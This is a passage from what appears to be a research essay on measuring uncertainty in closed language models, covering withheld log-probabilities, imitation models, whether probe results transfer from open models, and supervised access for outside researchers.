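Providers then restricted log-probabilities and related controls. The final layer is a small part of the model, and recovering it doesn't give anyone a working copy, but companies treat the size and design of their models as trade secrets, and a published attack tends to lead to better ones. Complete log-probabilities also determine the final activation up to a linear transformation, which is enough to train a last-layer probe, so researchers want access to the same numbers that companies want to withhold.

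The 2024 attack can't be the whole explanation, since Google introduced log-probabilities a year after it. Providers probably also want to make their models harder to copy. A list of 20 log-probabilities describes most of a distribution that a copier might otherwise need thousands of samples to estimate. The spread of reasoning models probably contributed too. According to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked log-probabilities since the first, o1-preview. For temperature, Google Cloud gives a different reason, saying that its models manage their own sampling for the best results.

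The log-probabilities a service returns may not be exactly what the model computed, because the provider can round them, add noise or leave out special tokens. One user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI calculates a separate set of probabilities for display, but offers no evidence. Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places changes each probability by at most half a per cent, which hardly affects a ranking of answers. Rounding matters more to someone trying to recover an activation, who has to solve thousands of equations at once.

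An experimenter can check for larger changes by sampling. If GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off and a temperature of 1, returns a probability of 0.24 for Sydney, about 240 of 1,000 samples should name Sydney, with a standard deviation of 14. A count of 300 would mean that either the returned probability was altered or the service samples in some undisclosed way. OpenAI may be doing undisclosed sampling, since a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that some of its earlier models accepted only a top-p of 0.98.

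### What researchers use instead

The most common substitute for a closed model is an open-weight model that researchers run on their own computers. Two free software libraries, TransformerLens and nnsight, let them read and change the model's activations. TransformerLens loads many kinds of open model into a common format and names every intermediate result, so a researcher can record the activation at layer 20 and the last token, or replace it before the next layer runs. With nnsight, researchers can do the same to a model in its original format. They can also use it to send their instructions to a remote server that hosts a model too large for most laboratories to run.

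These tools support every measurement in the ladder of access, including steering. TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights into a simpler equivalent form that preserves the output probabilities but changes some activations. A probe trained on the rewritten version may therefore fail on the original.

Uncertainty libraries also work on closed models, but with fewer scores. UQLM, the toolkit by Bouchard and colleagues, and LM-Polygraph, another open library, implement many of the scores described earlier, so a researcher can compare methods without writing each one from scratch. On GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, they can compute only the scores that need nothing but text, because the providers withhold log-probabilities. The providers also may not apply the temperature a researcher sets.

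A researcher can also run a closed model's answer through an open model and record the open model's log-probabilities or activations at each token. If Claude wrote "Sydney" and the open model assigns that word a low probability, the answer is worth checking. This method can support a claim about error, much as Pinocchio does. But the measurements come from the open model, so they can't show how uncertain Claude was when it wrote the answer.

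The most ambitious substitute is an imitation model, an open model trained to reproduce a closed model's answers to many prompts. Training minimises the imitator's average loss on those answers, which is lowest when its probabilities match the closed model's, so a good imitator's logits provide an estimate of the closed model's probabilities. For reasoning models, this estimate can be more useful than the original logits. After any one chain of reasoning, the original logits often give one answer nearly all the probability, whereas an imitator trained only on the final answers learns how often the chains lead to each answer.

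The training loss doesn't show how closely the imitator matches the closed model. A loss of 0.69 could come from a perfect copy of a model evenly split between two answers, or from an imitator that gives probability 0.5 to the single answer a confident model always gives. To tell these apart, the researcher has to sample the closed model repeatedly on new prompts and compare the answer frequencies with the imitator's probabilities. With only one training answer per question, the imitator also has to generalise from similar questions, so it can miss the closed model's uncertainty about a particular fact.

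Nothing in this training makes the imitator's activations resemble the closed model's. Like the two networks with identical outputs described earlier, the two models could decline the same questions because of different internal causes. Results from steering the imitator or probing its activations therefore apply only to the imitator. Imitation can support claims about the closed model's error and distribution, but not about its encoding, use or report.

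### The case for transfer

The evidence for transfer is strongest where researchers can test the closed model directly, so they don't have to assume it resembles an open one. Semantic entropy predicted errors about equally well in three families of open chat models, and it has worked on a set of models that included GPT-5-mini. Pinocchio ranked GPT-6 Astra's answers about as well as those of other models it wasn't trained on. In the abstention experiment, confidence predicted when GPT-4o would decline a question, as it did for three open models.

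Extending findings about activations to closed models takes a longer argument. Leading models, open or closed, are mostly transformers trained to predict similar text and then trained further on similar tasks. As of late 2026, the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so researchers no longer have to extrapolate from far weaker systems. Kumaran and colleagues' main result was that the information behind a stated confidence forms before the model is asked for it. They found this in both Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies.

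How much such agreement proves depends on how many model families it covers. Suppose a share s of all families shows some effect, and a researcher finds it in every one of n families chosen at random. The chance of that is sⁿ, so the researcher can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any share below

s = 0.05^(1/n)

If an effect appears in every model family tested, and those families were drawn at random, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all families with the effect is 0.37 for three families and 0.74 for ten. Three successes out of three therefore leave it quite possible that most families lack the effect. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because closed families are not a random draw and open developers often borrow designs and training data from one another. A finding in two or three families is a good reason to look for the effect in a closed model,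 but not to assume it's there.

### Reasons for doubt

A probe result from one model may not hold for another, even if their architectures are similar. Carmichael's strictest control left almost no probe signal in Llama 3.1 8B but some in Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and the same activation size. Outsiders don't know either of those figures for GPT-6 Astra. Similar benchmark scores don't show that a result will carry over either, because two models can reach the same answers by different computations.

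Model size may also matter. In Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the probe's lead nearly disappeared in the larger models, but those models were almost perfect at the task. Carmichael found no steady decline in the probe's lead with size. Probes have detected errors in models of up to 405 billion parameters, so it is reasonable to expect them to work on large closed models, but it is much harder to guess how much they would add to those models' logits.

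Reasoning is a more serious obstacle, because Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra always reason before they answer, and most of the activation experiments used models that didn't. In Magistral Small, the reasoning model that Kumaran and colleagues tested, noise at the line break had no effect, possibly because the written reasoning carried the same information. If so, findings about where Gemma represents confidence could be wrong for a model that has just written several thousand tokens, even if both models report their confidence equally well.

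Experiments on closed models avoid these problems, but outsiders often can't repeat the experiments. Lindsey's 2025 work on introspection in Claude needed access that only Anthropic has, so Singh and colleagues tried their extra controls on open models. Their negative results don't show whether Claude would have passed the same controls.

Even text-based experiments can't be repeated on the same model once a company retires it. OpenAI's model list gives shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for GPT-4, which wrote the biographies in the semantic entropy tests; 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 mini; and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o part of the abstention experiment through OpenAI's service, and GPT-6 Astra can't replace GPT-4o because it doesn't return the log-probabilities the experiment needs. Anyone who has downloaded Gemma 3 can keep running the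 same weights indefinitely.

### Company research and supervised access

Companies can run all of these tests on their own models, and some have. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained one of the company's models to predict P(IK). Such work is the most direct evidence about closed models, but the company chooses which experiments to run and which results to publish, and readers can't check whether a different prompt or a stronger baseline would have changed the outcome.

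In its two confidence papers, Google DeepMind steered Gemma, its own open model, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat those experiments. A company could also run the same code on its open and closed models and publish both sets of results. Outsiders could verify the results from the open models. If the two sets agreed across many experiments, there would be good reason to expect results from that company's open models to hold for its closed ones, but not to expect the same of another company's models.

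Supervised access would let outsiders choose the tests without receiving the model. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed levels of access for outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities, argue that technical safeguards and practices from other industries could probably manage the security risks. Researchers can already run experiments on activations without holding the weights, through the remote servers that nnsight uses, although those models are open.

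For a claim that activations encode uncertainty, the arrangement could be quite simple:

1. The outside researcher writes the questions and keeps the test answers secret.
2. The company trains a probe on a separate labelled set, using code the researcher supplies.
3. For each test question, the company returns the model's answer, the probe's score and the logit margin.
4. The researcher grades the answers and compares the two scores on the same questions.

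Because the company never sees the test labels, it can't tune the probe to them or drop questions on which the probe did badly. Returning two numbers per question would also expose far less about the model than returning thousands of log-probabilities per token. To test whether the model uses or reports the information the probe finds, the company would have to steer the model at strengths the researcher selects, repeat this with random vectors of the same length for comparison, and return all the resulting text.

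The researcher would still have to trust the company to run the researcher's code on the model it named. An independent inspector with access to the servers could check this, but then one more party would see the company's secrets. The tests would also need to be repeated often, because a probe result for one version is weak evidence about the next if training has changed the activations. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and already has a successor.
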